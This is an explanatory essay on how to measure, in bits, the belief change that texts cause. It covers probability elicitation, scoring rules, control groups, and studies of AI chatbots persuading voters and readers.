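If a question has two possible answers, readers only need to give one probability, from 0% to 100%. If it has more, they give a probability for each answer, and the total has to be 100%. *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (Wolff and Folli) used this format in a laboratory game where participants guessed which of four boxes another person had picked. If the answer is a quantity, such as the length of the closure in weeks, the researcher can divide the range into bins and ask for the probability of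 each. Full distributions are hard to measure reliably, and *Eliciting beliefs as distributions in online surveys* (Leemann, Stoetzer and Traunmueller, 2021) tested five ways of doing it. A single probability is easier for readers and researchers, and it is enough unless the text addresses several answers.

Studies of AI persuasion often ask people how much they agree with a claim instead of how likely they think it is, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) measured, as one outcome, people's attitude to raising the American federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), Moore, Goodman and colleagues asked "How much do you agree with the proposition shown?" about statements such as "Social media are making people stupid."

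Someone who answers 70 to that question is reporting how much she agrees with the statement, not how likely she thinks it is to be true. She may be certain that social media do a little harm, and pick 70 because she thinks "stupid" goes too far. Another person may pick 70 because he likes the sentiment, even if he has no idea about the facts. Agreement also doesn't follow the rules of probability. An ambivalent person could give 60 out of 100 to both a statement and its opposite, whereas credences in a claim and its denial must add up to 100%.

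A slider can record either a probability or a degree of agreement, depending on its labels. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 Americans judged factual claims and opinions before and after reading a short AI-generated response. The slider ran from "certainly false" to "certainly true" for factual claims, where its position stood for a probability, and from "completely disagree" to "completely agree" for opinions. Wu and colleagues analysed both on one scale, which is reasonable for comparing movement in points, but only the ratings of factual claims could be converted to bits.

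Another problem is that changes in belief can't be computed in bits when readers answer on a scale of words, because nobody knows what probability each reader has in mind for a word such as "likely". Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, collected 3,000 ratings of everyday inferences on a five-point scale of this kind: impossible, technically possible, plausible, likely and very likely. The wording may also have influenced the results. When participants read an AI-written argument that a correct answer was plausible, their average rating of it fell by 0.26 points on one set of questions and 0.44 on another. Palta and colleagues suggest that readers took the argument to mean that the answer was at most plausible, which is one step below "likely" on this scale. Asking for a percentage would at least avoid using the same words in the scale and the argument.

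Better wording may not help with opinions about policy or value, because readers may have no credence to report. Philosophers disagree about whether "The minimum wage should be $15" can be true or false. On some views, it expresses support for a policy, and a person can't assign a probability to her own support being correct. On others, it can be true, and someone could be 70% confident of it, but no observation would settle whether it is true.

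A researcher interested in opinions about a policy can ask readers how likely they think a related factual claim is, such as that restaurants in a state that raises its minimum wage to $15 will employ fewer people a year later. The answers are credences, but a text could change them without changing support for the policy. Alternatively, the researcher can keep the agreement ratings and compute mutual information, which requires only the frequency of each answer. This is legitimate as long as the researcher doesn't present the result as a change in credence.

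### Paying for honest answers

People answering a survey have little reason to think hard about whether they are 70% or 80% sure. A scoring rule gives them a reason by paying them based on both their report and what turns out to be true. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) defines a rule as proper if a person's expected payment is highest when she reports her actual belief.

Under the logarithmic rule, the resident's payment depends on the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true answer. Suppose the researcher offers her $10 plus $1 × log₂ of that probability. The logarithm is never positive, so she can get at most $10. She believes the chance of a closure is 80%. If she reports 80%, she gets $9.68 if the bridge closes and $7.68 if it stays open, for an average of 0.8 × 9.68 + 0.2 × 7.68 = $9.28. The table gives the averages for other reports, along with her chances of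 a prize under the binarized rule, which is explained below.

| Report | Log rule: if it closes | Log rule: if it stays open | Log rule: her average | Binarized: if it closes | Binarized: if it stays open | Binarized: her average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10.00 | unlimited loss | unlimited loss | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | $9.85 | $6.68 | $9.21 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | $9.68 | $7.68 | $9.28 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
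| 70% | $9.49 | $8.26 | $9.24 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 50% | $9.00 | $9.00 | $9.00 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Exaggerating to 90% gains her 17 cents if the claim is true, which she thinks is likely, and costs her a dollar if it is false. In general, for a true credence p and a report r, the expected payment is highest where p/r = (1 − p)/(1 − r), which holds only when r = p. Repeating her old answer of 50% would cost her 28 cents on average, which is the KL divergence of her new credence from her old one at a dollar per bit.

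The drawback of the logarithmic rule is the unlimited loss in the top row, which no experimenter can collect, so the rule needs a limit on how extreme a report may be. The quadratic rule avoids this by subtracting the squared error. It pays 1 − (1 − r)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − r² if it is false, so even a wrong report of 100% costs only a dollar. It is also proper, but when the payment is in money, both rules rely on people caring only about their average winnings. A cautious person will move her report towards 50%, where the payment is the same whether or not the claim is true.

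Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, solved this problem by fixing the prize and letting the report change the chance of winning it. The experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the participant wins if her squared error is smaller than that number. If she reports 80% and the bridge closes, her squared error is 0.04, which gives her a 96% chance of winning. Whatever her attitude to risk, she should want the best chance of the prize, and she gets it by reporting her true belief.

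The remaining assumption is that the prize is worth the same to her whether or not the bridge closes. If it closes, she will be paying for the ferry, so the prize might be worth 1.5 times as much to her. She would then do best to report 1.5 times her true odds, and a real move from 50% to 80% would appear as a move from 60% to 86%. Her log-odds shift would still be 2 bits, because the factor of 1.5 is in both answers and cancels, but her entropy reduction would be 0.38 bits instead of 0.28.

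The binarized rule became the standard choice in experimental economics, but Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that explaining it to people can make their answers worse. They asked students in Pittsburgh how likely it was that a red urn had been picked rather than a blue one. The students had been told the probability beforehand, so the honest answer was known. They were also all told that accurate reports gave the best chance of winning $8. Some saw the exact chances on screen for every possible report, much like the binarized columns above. These students gave false reports 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who saw no such numbers.

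When the true probability was not 50%, the gap was wider, at 52.8% against 20.3%. More than half of the false reports in the group with full information lay between the truth and 50%. Some participants wrote afterwards that they had stayed at 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize. In another group, which learned the chances through feedback after each round, the share of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

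Readers may be tempted to misreport under this rule because an answer 10 points away from what they believe lowers their chance of winning by only one percentage point, worth about 8 cents on average for an $8 prize. Danz and colleagues give the example of someone who is 99% sure and reports 89%. Her chance of winning rises from 2% to 21% in the unlikely case and falls very little in the likely one. This is a serious problem for a study in bits, because the two reports are 3.6 bits apart in log-odds. Under the logarithmic rule at a dollar a bit, she would lose 12 cents on average for the same error, compared with 3 cents for reporting 60% when she believes 50%, so that rule at least gives a stronger incentive where the error is larger in bits.

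The finding has had a mixed reception. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed the pull towards the centre, but from the original data. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, describes new experiments with John Kagel that did not reproduce it. Of individuals who saw the binarized rule, 96.6% gave the right answer when it was 60%, against 92.1% of those who saw no details. When the right answer was 50%, those who saw the rule did worse, at 84.8% against 93.7%. These two questions are a weak test, since a true probability of 50% or 60% leaves hardly any room for a pull towards 50%. Stronger evidence comes from pairs of participants who had to agree on answers in a chat window, where Healy found almost no talk of gaming the payment. Few people exploited even a deliberately bad rule that rewards answers of 0% and 100%. Healy suspects that an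 imprecise slider and payment figures that changed on every screen contributed to the Pittsburgh result.

The case for elaborate payments is even weaker in online studies, where research on AI persuasion usually takes place. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, compared the binarized rule and another paid method with simply asking. According to a summary of the study, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, the binarized rule produced systematically larger errors than unpaid answers, including among numerate participants.

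A sensible compromise is to pay for accuracy, tell people that honest answers pay best, and keep the numbers off the answer screen. In Pittsburgh, 60 participants could ask to see the details at the end, and one did. Healy also recommends a different payment method that is easier to explain. The participant chooses between "$8 if the bridge closes" and "$8 with a 1% chance", then a 2% chance, and so on up to 100%. The experimenter picks one of these choices at random and pays her according to the option she chose. Her credence is the percentage at which she switches from the bridge option to the stated chance. If she misstates it, she gets the option she likes less in some of the choices.

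All of these methods require the researcher to know the truth. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) notes that scoring rules don't apply when the experimenter can't observe the truth, and proposes inferring it from what participants expect others to believe. This depends on strong assumptions about how people reason. For the bridge, the researcher can wait a year and then pay, but no later event will settle an opinion, so Wu and colleagues based their $1.60 bonus on the factual questions alone.

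### Fifty-fifty, rounding and certainty

Some people answer 50% because they think both outcomes are equally likely, and others because they have no idea. Wolff and Folli contrast a coin toss, where 50% is the only sensible answer, with a football match whose odds a fan keeps revising as he thinks about it. The average of his estimates might also be 50%, but on a different day he may say 33% or 60%.

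The difference matters most in the answer readers give before reading the text. If a reader who had never heard of the bridge answers 50% before the article and 80% after it, the formulas give 2 bits, the same as for a neighbour who had weighed the evidence and found it balanced. Wu and colleagues blocked the 50% position to make people take a side. This removes the ambiguous answer but doesn't show what people would have meant by it, and an undecided reader who moves from 49% to 51% then counts as having switched sides, although she has moved by only 0.12 bits. It's better to leave 50% available and ask everyone who chooses it whether they meant "equally likely" or "no idea". The researcher can then report the results with and without the "no idea" group, since leaving them out altogether would discard the people to whom the article was news.

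Rounding causes larger errors in log-odds near the ends of the scale. If people round to the nearest ten, an answer of 50% could stand for anything from 45% to 55%, a range of 0.58 bits. An answer of 90% could stand for anything from 85% to 95%, a range of 1.75 bits. A slider that moves in steps of 1% can't distinguish 99.6% from certainty. One remedy is to let people who answer above 98% or below 2% choose among chances such as 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million.

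Even so, some readers will answer 0% or 100%, which have infinite log-odds. The usual fix is a cap, which replaces every answer beyond some limit with the limit itself. The table shows a reader who goes from 50% to "100%".

| Cap | Log-odds shift | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.2 | 0.71 |
| 99% | 6.6 | 0.92 |
| 99.9% | 10.0 | 0.99 |
| None | infinite | 1.00 |

For a reader who moves from 50% to 100%, capping answers at 99.9% instead of 99% adds more than 3 bits to the log-odds shift but less than a tenth of a bit to the KL divergence. The cap can therefore change which of two texts has the larger average log-odds shift. Suppose one article moves every reader from 50% to 80%, while another moves a quarter of its readers from 50% to 100% and leaves the rest at 50%. The first article's average shift is 2 bits. The second's is 1.7 bits with a cap at 99% and 2.5 bits with a cap at 99.9%.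 The first article has the higher average KL divergence whatever the cap, with 0.28 bits against at most 0.25.

KL divergence can depend heavily on the cap. A reader who begins at "100%" and becomes undecided scores 2.3 bits with a cap at 99% and 4.0 bits with a cap at 99.9%, because the formula divides by her old credence in an answer she had ruled out, and the cap sets that credence. Only entropy reduction is stable both when readers become certain and when they stop being certain.

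No cap is correct, so the researcher should choose one before seeing the data and repeat the analysis with another. If the conclusion depends on the cap, the result is inconclusive. It also helps to report the number of readers who gave extreme answers and the median log-odds shift, which doesn't depend on the cap unless about half of the readers were certain. A short quiz on the instructions reduces the number of extreme answers.

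### When to ask

To compute each reader's change in belief, the researcher has to ask both before and after the text, and the first answer may affect the second. After typing 50%, the resident may adjust too little from that number, or she may not want to seem easily swayed by a 300-word article. If she now believes 80% but reports 70%, her measured log-odds shift is 1.2 bits instead of 2, and her KL divergence is 0.12 bits instead of 0.28.

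Political scientists used to avoid asking twice for this reason. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston tested the worry in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* by running experiments with and without the earlier question. An earlier version, *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, reports much greater precision and "little to no bias" across the comparisons. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* describes a partial replication with six classic experiments and 13,163 American adults, and concludes that asking twice is better for most survey experiments.

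That is good evidence for asking twice, though it concerns average effects in ordinary survey experiments. An average in points can be right even if a few answers near 0% or 100% are off, but those answers influence an average in log-odds the most. Researchers can skip the first question for a random part of the sample and check whether the later answers look the same. They can also hide the first answer when they ask again. Wu and colleagues marked it on the slider, which makes it easy to record a small change accurately but also easy to leave the slider where it was.

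Asking people directly whether the text changed their minds is a poor substitute for asking how likely they think a claim is. Moore and colleagues warn that people tend to answer a different question, such as whether they liked the argument. They note that asking people what they would have thought without the text works better.

Asking readers about the claim before they read the text also reveals what the study is about. A resident who estimates the bridge's chances and then immediately reads an article about them can guess that the researcher hopes the estimate will change. When people report what they think the researcher wants, it is called a demand effect. Paying readers for accuracy reduces this only weakly. Under the binarized rule with an $8 prize, a reader who believes 60% but reports 80% to be helpful loses 32 cents on average and adds 1.4 bits to the log-odds shift. It helps more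 to mix the claim with several others that the text doesn't mention, and to ask the first round of questions a few days before the reading.

Asking readers again some weeks later doesn't show how much of an effect was politeness, because two different causes would produce the same drop in the effect. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* explains that an effect could fade because people no longer feel pressure to please the researcher, or because they have forgotten what they read.

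One question at the end is enough for a single article, but when a text comes in several parts, or the reader is in conversation with an AI system, the researcher can also ask after every message, as Moore and colleagues did. This shows where beliefs moved, but Moore and colleagues acknowledge that repeated questions can change how people behave and may encourage them to settle on a stable answer. Rounding also becomes a bigger problem. Suppose each of four messages gives a reader 0.15 bits of evidence, taking her gradually from 50% to 60%. If she rounds to the nearest ten, she reports 50% after the first message and 60% after each of the others. The recorded shifts are then 0, 0.58, 0 and 0 bits, which wrongly attributes the whole change to the second message.

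## Comparing readers of the text with a control group

A researcher can compute how many bits residents' beliefs moved by comparing their answers to the same question before and after they read the bridge article, but she can't yet attribute the change to the article. The council may have announced the closure on local radio that afternoon, or answering the question the first time may have made residents think more about it.

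Chance variation in the first answer can also look like persuasion. Someone whose first answer was unusually high, partly by chance, will tend to give a lower one next time whatever they read in between, an effect called regression to the mean. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) contains a good example. Some supporters of the Liberal leader Mark Carney talked with a pro-Carney AI before Canada's 2025 election. Those who had put their chance of voting below 100% raised it by 5.4 points on average, while those who had said 100% lowered it by 1.2 points. The drop probably occurred because people who start at 100% can only go down, which is how Lin and colleagues explain a similar drop in Poland, and not because the AI discouraged Carney's keenest voters.

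### What random assignment adds

The effect of the article on a resident is the difference between her answer after reading it and the answer she would have given at the same moment without it. Nobody can observe both answers, so the researcher can toss a coin for each resident, give the article to those who get heads, and use the others as a control group. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in everything that came before the toss, including things the researcher never thought to measure. The radio announcement reaches both groups, and both contain about the same share of careless answers. If their later answers differ by more than chance would explain, the article caused the difference.

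Suppose every reader goes from 50% to 80%, and everyone in the control group goes from 50% to 60% because of the radio. The readers moved 2 bits in log-odds and the control group moved 0.58, so the article contributed 1.42 bits. The same subtraction works for entropy reduction and the log score gain.

Subtracting the control group's KL divergence from the readers' doesn't give the article's effect. The subtraction gives 0.28 − 0.03 = 0.25 bits, but the article moved readers from the 60% they would have reached without it to 80%, which is only 0.13 bits. We can calculate the 0.13 only because everyone in a group gives the same answer in this example. In a real study, the researcher doesn't know where each reader would have ended up without the article, so she can report the average KL divergence in each group but not the average that the article caused. This is a good reason to lead with the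 log-odds shift when the question is about cause.

Random assignment also isolates only the effect of what the researcher randomised. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), 935 American voters divided 100% between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, had five exchanges with one of three language models chosen at random, and then divided it again. Comparing the three groups can show that one model moved voters more than another, but not how far voters would have drifted without a conversation, because everyone had one.

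Random assignment keeps the two groups comparable only if people stay in the study. If sceptics close the page halfway through the article, the average shift among the remaining readers will overstate the text's effect. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 2% and 4% of participants after assignment, so they repeated the analysis as if none of these people had changed their minds, and the main results held. The equivalent check in bits is to record a shift of zero for everyone who left.

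### What the control group should read

The size of an effect depends on which groups are compared. Suppose a researcher randomly divides residents into five groups, and everyone in a group ends up with the same credence in the closure. The figures are invented.

| What the group reads | Credence afterwards | Lead of the AI article, in bits of log-odds | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
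| Nothing | 50% | 2.00 | whether reading the article changes beliefs at all |
| An AI article about gardening | 52% | 1.88 | whether the content matters, beyond reading something in a study |
| A plain list of the article's facts | 71% | 0.71 | what the writing adds to the facts |
| A journalist's article on the closure | 76% | 0.34 | whether the AI persuades better than a person |
| The AI article | 80% | | |

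An accurate headline could therefore put the article's effect at 2 bits or at a third of a bit. Giving the control group an unrelated text is usually better than giving it nothing to read, because both groups then spend the same time and effort. It doesn't remove demand effects, though, since only people who read about the bridge can guess which way the researcher hopes their beliefs will move.

An AI-generated text should be compared with a human-written one of the same length, subject and byline. Early studies of this kind found little difference in persuasiveness. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes experiments in which arguments by Claude 3 Opus were about as persuasive as human ones, and GPT-4's political messages were about as persuasive as those of professional consultants.

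Later comparisons favour AI, but in some of them the AI and human messages differ in more than their author. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, a chat with an AI raised the share of Americans who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 points over a control group that watched an unrelated video. A human advocate's video raised it by 13.5 points. The advocate's video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical chat had seven turns and 614 words from the AI. Because of these differences, the result doesn't show that AI makes better arguments, though it is useful to a campaign choosing between a chatbot and its usual advert. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a similar experiment with an older model, had found no significant difference between the effects of the chatbot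 and the video.

Measuring AI and human persuasion in the same experiment is still much better than taking the human figure from another study. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) compares the new AI results with an estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one point. Such comparisons are unreliable because the participants and settings differ between studies.

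The control that matters most in practice depends on what the text replaces. If the local paper would otherwise have sent a reporter to the bridge, the AI article's effect on the town is 2 bits minus the effect the reporter's article would have had. If the paper would have printed nothing, the effect is the full 2 bits.

### The election experiments

In December 2025, *Nature* and *Science* each published a large study of AI persuasion. In the *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues first tested 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strong support for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strong support for Donald Trump). They then had a three-round conversation with an AI that argued for one of the two candidates, chosen at random, and rated their preference again. Afterwards, the group whose AI argued for Harris and the group whose AI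 argued for Trump were 2.9 points apart. The same design gave gaps of 10.0 points among 1,530 Canadians and 9.9 points among 2,118 Poles.

These experiments had no neutral control group, so each gap is the sum of a shift towards one candidate and a shift towards the other. In Canada, preferences moved 4.6 points towards Carney in one group and 5.2 points towards his Conservative rival, Pierre Poilievre, in the other, which together account for nearly the whole gap. The effect of a chatbot promoting a single candidate would probably be about half the published figure.

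A fourth experiment, on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, did include a control AI for voters with strong views. Among strong opponents, support for the proposal was 14.8 points higher after a conversation with an AI in favour than after one with the control AI. Among strong supporters, an AI against the proposal lowered support by 5.6 points. The first comparison included only 99 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 6 to 24 points.

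None of these experiments gave a control group the plain facts, but in Canada and Poland Lin and colleagues told some of the AIs to argue without facts, evidence or reasoning. The gap between the opposed groups shrank from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. So more than half of the effect depended on the material that the instruction removed, whether or not it was accurate. This makes it plausible that a bare list of facts would produce much of the effect, but doesn't prove it, because facts may persuade people only as part of an argument.

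Sources conflict on what the participants knew. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the study, they knew that the AI would try to persuade them. According to the study's supplement, the researchers told the American participants that the AI was neutral and revealed its instructions only afterwards. The supplement is the better source, and if it is right, participants had less reason to change their answers just to please the researchers.

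### Testing the AI and its human rivals

In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models argue with British adults over 707 political issues. On average, a conversation moved agreement 9.4 points further than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They also assigned the model and its instructions at random, so the study contains many smaller experiments. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the AI personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points. Two versions of GPT-4o with different later training were 3.5 points apart, more than the 1.6 points associated with ten times the computing power.

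None of this shows how an AI compares with a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested that in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. They randomly assigned each person to talk with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, ChatGPT about something non-political. Participants didn't learn whether their partner was human. This is a cleaner test than giving the control group nothing to read, since everyone spent time exchanging messages.

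| Human persuaders | Effect compared with the control chat, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This raised their effect to 9.7 points, still 4.1 points below the AI's in the same experiment.

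The gap closed only when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. With the limits in place, the difference between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval of about 1.7 points either way. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Length and speed changed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more, but the AI's lead evidently depended on how much it could write in the time available.

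The last experiment measured donations. After a conversation, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, talking with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking with a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

### From a conversation to a single text

Nearly all of these figures come from conversations, and readers of an article can't get their objections answered. The best evidence on the difference comes from the 2025 experiments, where a 200-word message moved people about 7 points. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the message had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

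Applying that fraction to the newer models would be risky. At 294 words per reply and about six replies, the unrestricted AI of 2026 wrote almost 2,000 words per conversation, ten times as much as the static message, so some of the advantage of conversation may come from length. The slowed-down AI wrote about 350 words, not much more than the bridge article, and moved people nearly 10 points, compared with 7 for a static message, but the models, issues and participants also differed. A direct test would give one group a conversation and another group an article of the same length with the same claims.

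Losing personal tailoring seems to matter less. Tailoring added little in the 2025 experiments, and the Polish experiment found no reliable difference between AIs that had the participant's personal details and AIs that didn't. Human and AI authors may rank differently in print. If a newspaper asks a journalist and an AI for 300 words each, and the journalist can take all morning, the AI loses the advantage that let it beat the debaters.

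### An election effect in bits

Vanguard reports that David Rand, a senior author of both December studies, said roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched their vote, and about one in 25 in the United States. The first figure can be converted to bits with a simplified example. If half of each group initially supports a candidate, nobody in the control group switches, and one in ten people in the other group switch to her, support ends at 50% in the control group and 60% in the other. The odds rise from 1:1 to 1.5:1, a log-odds shift of 0.58 bits.

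We can now compute the mutual information between a person's group and her yes-or-no answer, assuming equal numbers in both groups. Overall, 55% say yes, which gives an entropy of 0.993 bits. The entropies within the groups are 1 bit and 0.971 bits, an average of 0.985. Knowing the group therefore removes 0.007 bits of uncertainty about a person's answer.

The number is so small because it measures how much you can learn from one person's answer about which group they were in, and most people would have given the same answer in either group. If you guessed that everyone who said "yes" was in the persuaded group and everyone who said "no" was in the control group, you would be right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

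In an election in a town of 10,000 voters, the same change turns a tie into a win by 2,000 votes. If people vote independently, chance typically moves the winner's total by only about 50 votes, so anyone who knew that the town had started at 50% could tell from the count whether the campaign had reached it. The whole count therefore gives almost 1 bit of information about whether the campaign reached the town, compared with 0.007 bits from a single vote.

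The next table applies the same calculation to the shares that Lin and colleagues estimated for each candidate after a conversation with an AI that opposed or supported that candidate. The figures in bits were converted from those shares, assuming equal groups, and do not appear in the study.

| Candidate | Share after opposing AI | Share after supporting AI | Log-odds shift | Mutual information |
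|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris, United States | 48.5% | 51.6% | 0.18 | 0.0007 |
| Carney, Canada | 44.9% | 53.4% | 0.49 | 0.005 |
| Trzaskowski, Poland (first round) | 30.5% | 40.0% | 0.60 | 0.007 |

The Canadian shift in log-odds is less than three times the American one, but the mutual information is more than seven times as large. For small effects, mutual information grows with the square of the gap between the groups, so a text that is half as persuasive scores about a quarter as many bits.

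Mutual information also depends on how many people the researcher puts in each group, which has nothing to do with persuasion. If only a tenth of participants are in the control group, the move from 50% to 60% gives 0.003 bits, compared with 0.007 for an even split. Researchers often keep control groups small to save money, so anyone comparing mutual information across studies should first recalculate it for an even split.

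The 0.58 bits describe a shift in the share of votes, not in any one person's belief. The vote count would be the same whether each of the one in ten who switched went from 49% to 51% sure of their new choice, a shift of 0.12 bits, or from 1% to 99%, a shift of 13.3 bits.

### Readers who move in opposite directions

Comparing readers' average belief with a control group's can miss an article's effect. If an article moves half of its readers from 50% to 80% and the other half from 50% to 20%, their average stays at 50%, the same as in a control group whose beliefs didn't change. The average log-odds shift is also zero in both groups, because the readers' shifts of +2 and −2 bits cancel. The average KL divergence does differ, at 0.28 bits for the readers and zero for the control group.

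The researcher can see this only if she has each reader's earlier answer or looks at the spread of the later ones. But the spread alone can also miss a change. If half of the town starts at 80% and half at 20%, and the article makes the two halves swap, the later answers have the same distribution as the control group's. The mutual information between group and answer is then zero, although every reader has moved 4 bits in log-odds.

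Something like this may have happened in Poland. When the AI arguing for Karol Nawrocki avoided facts, the average preference moved only 0.4 points in his favour, but his own supporters moved 3.3 points towards his opponent. Lin and colleagues write that the AI caused this, but the figure is a before-and-after change, and people who start near one end of a scale tend to drift towards the middle anyway. A neutral control group would have shown how much of the 3.3 points was drift.

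### Groups that are easy to tell apart

Mutual information can also be high even when the effect is trivial. Suppose everyone in the control group answers exactly 50%, and everyone who read the article answers exactly 51%. The article has moved each reader by 0.06 bits in log-odds and 0.0003 bits in KL divergence. But anyone who sees an answer of 51% knows that the person read the article. The mutual information between group and reported credence is therefore 1 bit, the maximum for two equal groups, and it would still be 1 bit if every reader had answered 99%.

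Rounding the answers to the nearest ten would turn both 50 and 51 into 50 and reduce the mutual information from 1 bit to zero. Real answers are more scattered, so the groups overlap and the result falls between zero and 1 bit, but it still measures how well the answers separate the groups, not how far anyone moved. Fine-grained answers also bias the estimate upwards in small samples. Yes-or-no answers avoid most of this bias, but they miss any change in belief that doesn't change the answer.

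### Results that can't become credences

Both Hackenburg studies measured attitudes in points of agreement with policy positions, which no formula turns into bits of belief. The same goes for the candidate preferences in the election experiments. The scale in the supplement runs from strong support for one candidate to strong support for the other, although Nature Asia describes these preferences as the likelihood of voting for either candidate, which would be a credence. In *Hidden Persuaders*, an answer of 70 for Biden meant leaning towards him, not a 70% chance of anything, though the percentages look even more like probabilities because they add up to 100.

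Vote choices, support for a policy and the decision to donate are yes-or-no outcomes. If a researcher knows the share of yes outcomes in the control group, she can report the group's log-odds shift and the mutual information between outcome and assignment. The amount donated is neither a credence nor a yes-or-no answer, so she can report it in pence.

In the election experiments, the closest measure to a credence is the question about whether people would vote, with answers from "definitely will not vote" to "definitely will vote". The median American answered 100% before the conversation began. Most of the sample therefore started at infinity on the log-odds scale, so the result would depend mainly on where the log-odds were capped.

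Even if every study had asked for credences, using the average credences to calculate bits could understate how much readers changed their beliefs. Suppose half of the readers start at 10% and half at 90%, and an article gives each of them 2 bits of evidence. They end at 31% and 97%, so the average credence goes from 50% to 64%. Converting those two averages gives a change of 0.83 bits, less than half of each reader's actual change.

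## Checking that the text was read, understood and remembered

A controlled experiment can show that the bridge article didn't change residents' beliefs, but not why. Perhaps most of them read only the headline, or perhaps they read the whole article and didn't believe it. The researcher records zero bits in both cases, but an editor who wants to inform the town would have to fix a different problem in each.

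A text has a lasting effect only if a person sees, reads, understands and accepts it, and remembers at least its conclusion. Uptake means all of these steps together. A researcher can check each step, but every check misses something.

| Step | What a researcher can observe | What this misses | How a zero could arise here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | The page loaded or the email arrived | Whether the person looked at it | The article was further down the page than she scrolled |
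| Read | Time on the page, scrolling, eye movements | Whether she took in the words | She skimmed and skipped the line about the closure |
| Understood | Answers to questions about the text | Whether she thinks the text is right | She thought it was about another bridge |
| Accepted | Her credence, compared with a control group's | Why she believed or doubted it | She thinks the newspaper is unreliable |
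| Remembered | Her credence some weeks later | Whether other news has changed it since | She forgot the article and went back to her old estimate |

### Words on the screen

Websites record what they display, which may not be what people read. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment that The Washington Post ran on 37,561 readers in October and November 2024. When readers searched the newspaper's archive, the control group got the usual list of articles, and the others got the same list below an AI-written answer that cited up to five articles.

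In the study by Lee and colleagues, readers with AI answers consumed 82% more information by the main measure, which counts a displayed answer as much as an opened article, however short the answer is. Measured in words, the increase was 14%, from 1,710 to 1,953 per reader, and the AI answers supplied 126 of those words. Among readers with AI answers, 35% opened an article on one of the site's most widely read topics. Including those who only had an AI answer on such a topic displayed raises the share to 55%, but these additional readers may have read nothing about it. The researchers acknowledge that they measured the information provided, not how fully people read or understood it.

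Time on the page is slightly better evidence. Readers with AI answers spent 74 seconds per search, compared with 60 in the control group, which is consistent with their reading the answers. Time per word is harder to interpret. On article pages, the control group spent 0.15 seconds per word, or 400 words a minute. Most people read more slowly than that, so many of these readers probably skimmed or left early. On search pages with an AI answer, people spent 0.86 seconds per word of the answer, or 70 words a minute, but they were also looking at the sources and the list of results.

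The time a reader keeps a text open can show that they didn't read all of it, but can't confirm that they did. Most adults need over a minute to read the 300-word bridge article, so a resident who closed it after five seconds didn't read it all. A resident who kept it open for ten minutes may have been doing something else.

### Surprising words and changed beliefs

Some researchers try to calculate from the text itself how much mental effort it takes to read. They use surprisal, which measures how improbable a word is in its context. A word with probability p, given the words before it, has a surprisal of log₂(1/p) bits. *Towards a Similarity-adjusted Surprisal Theory* (2024) explains that a reader must update her beliefs about the sentence's meaning to comprehend a word, and that, according to surprisal theory, the effort of that update equals the word's surprisal. Many experiments support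 the theory by showing that people read improbable words more slowly.

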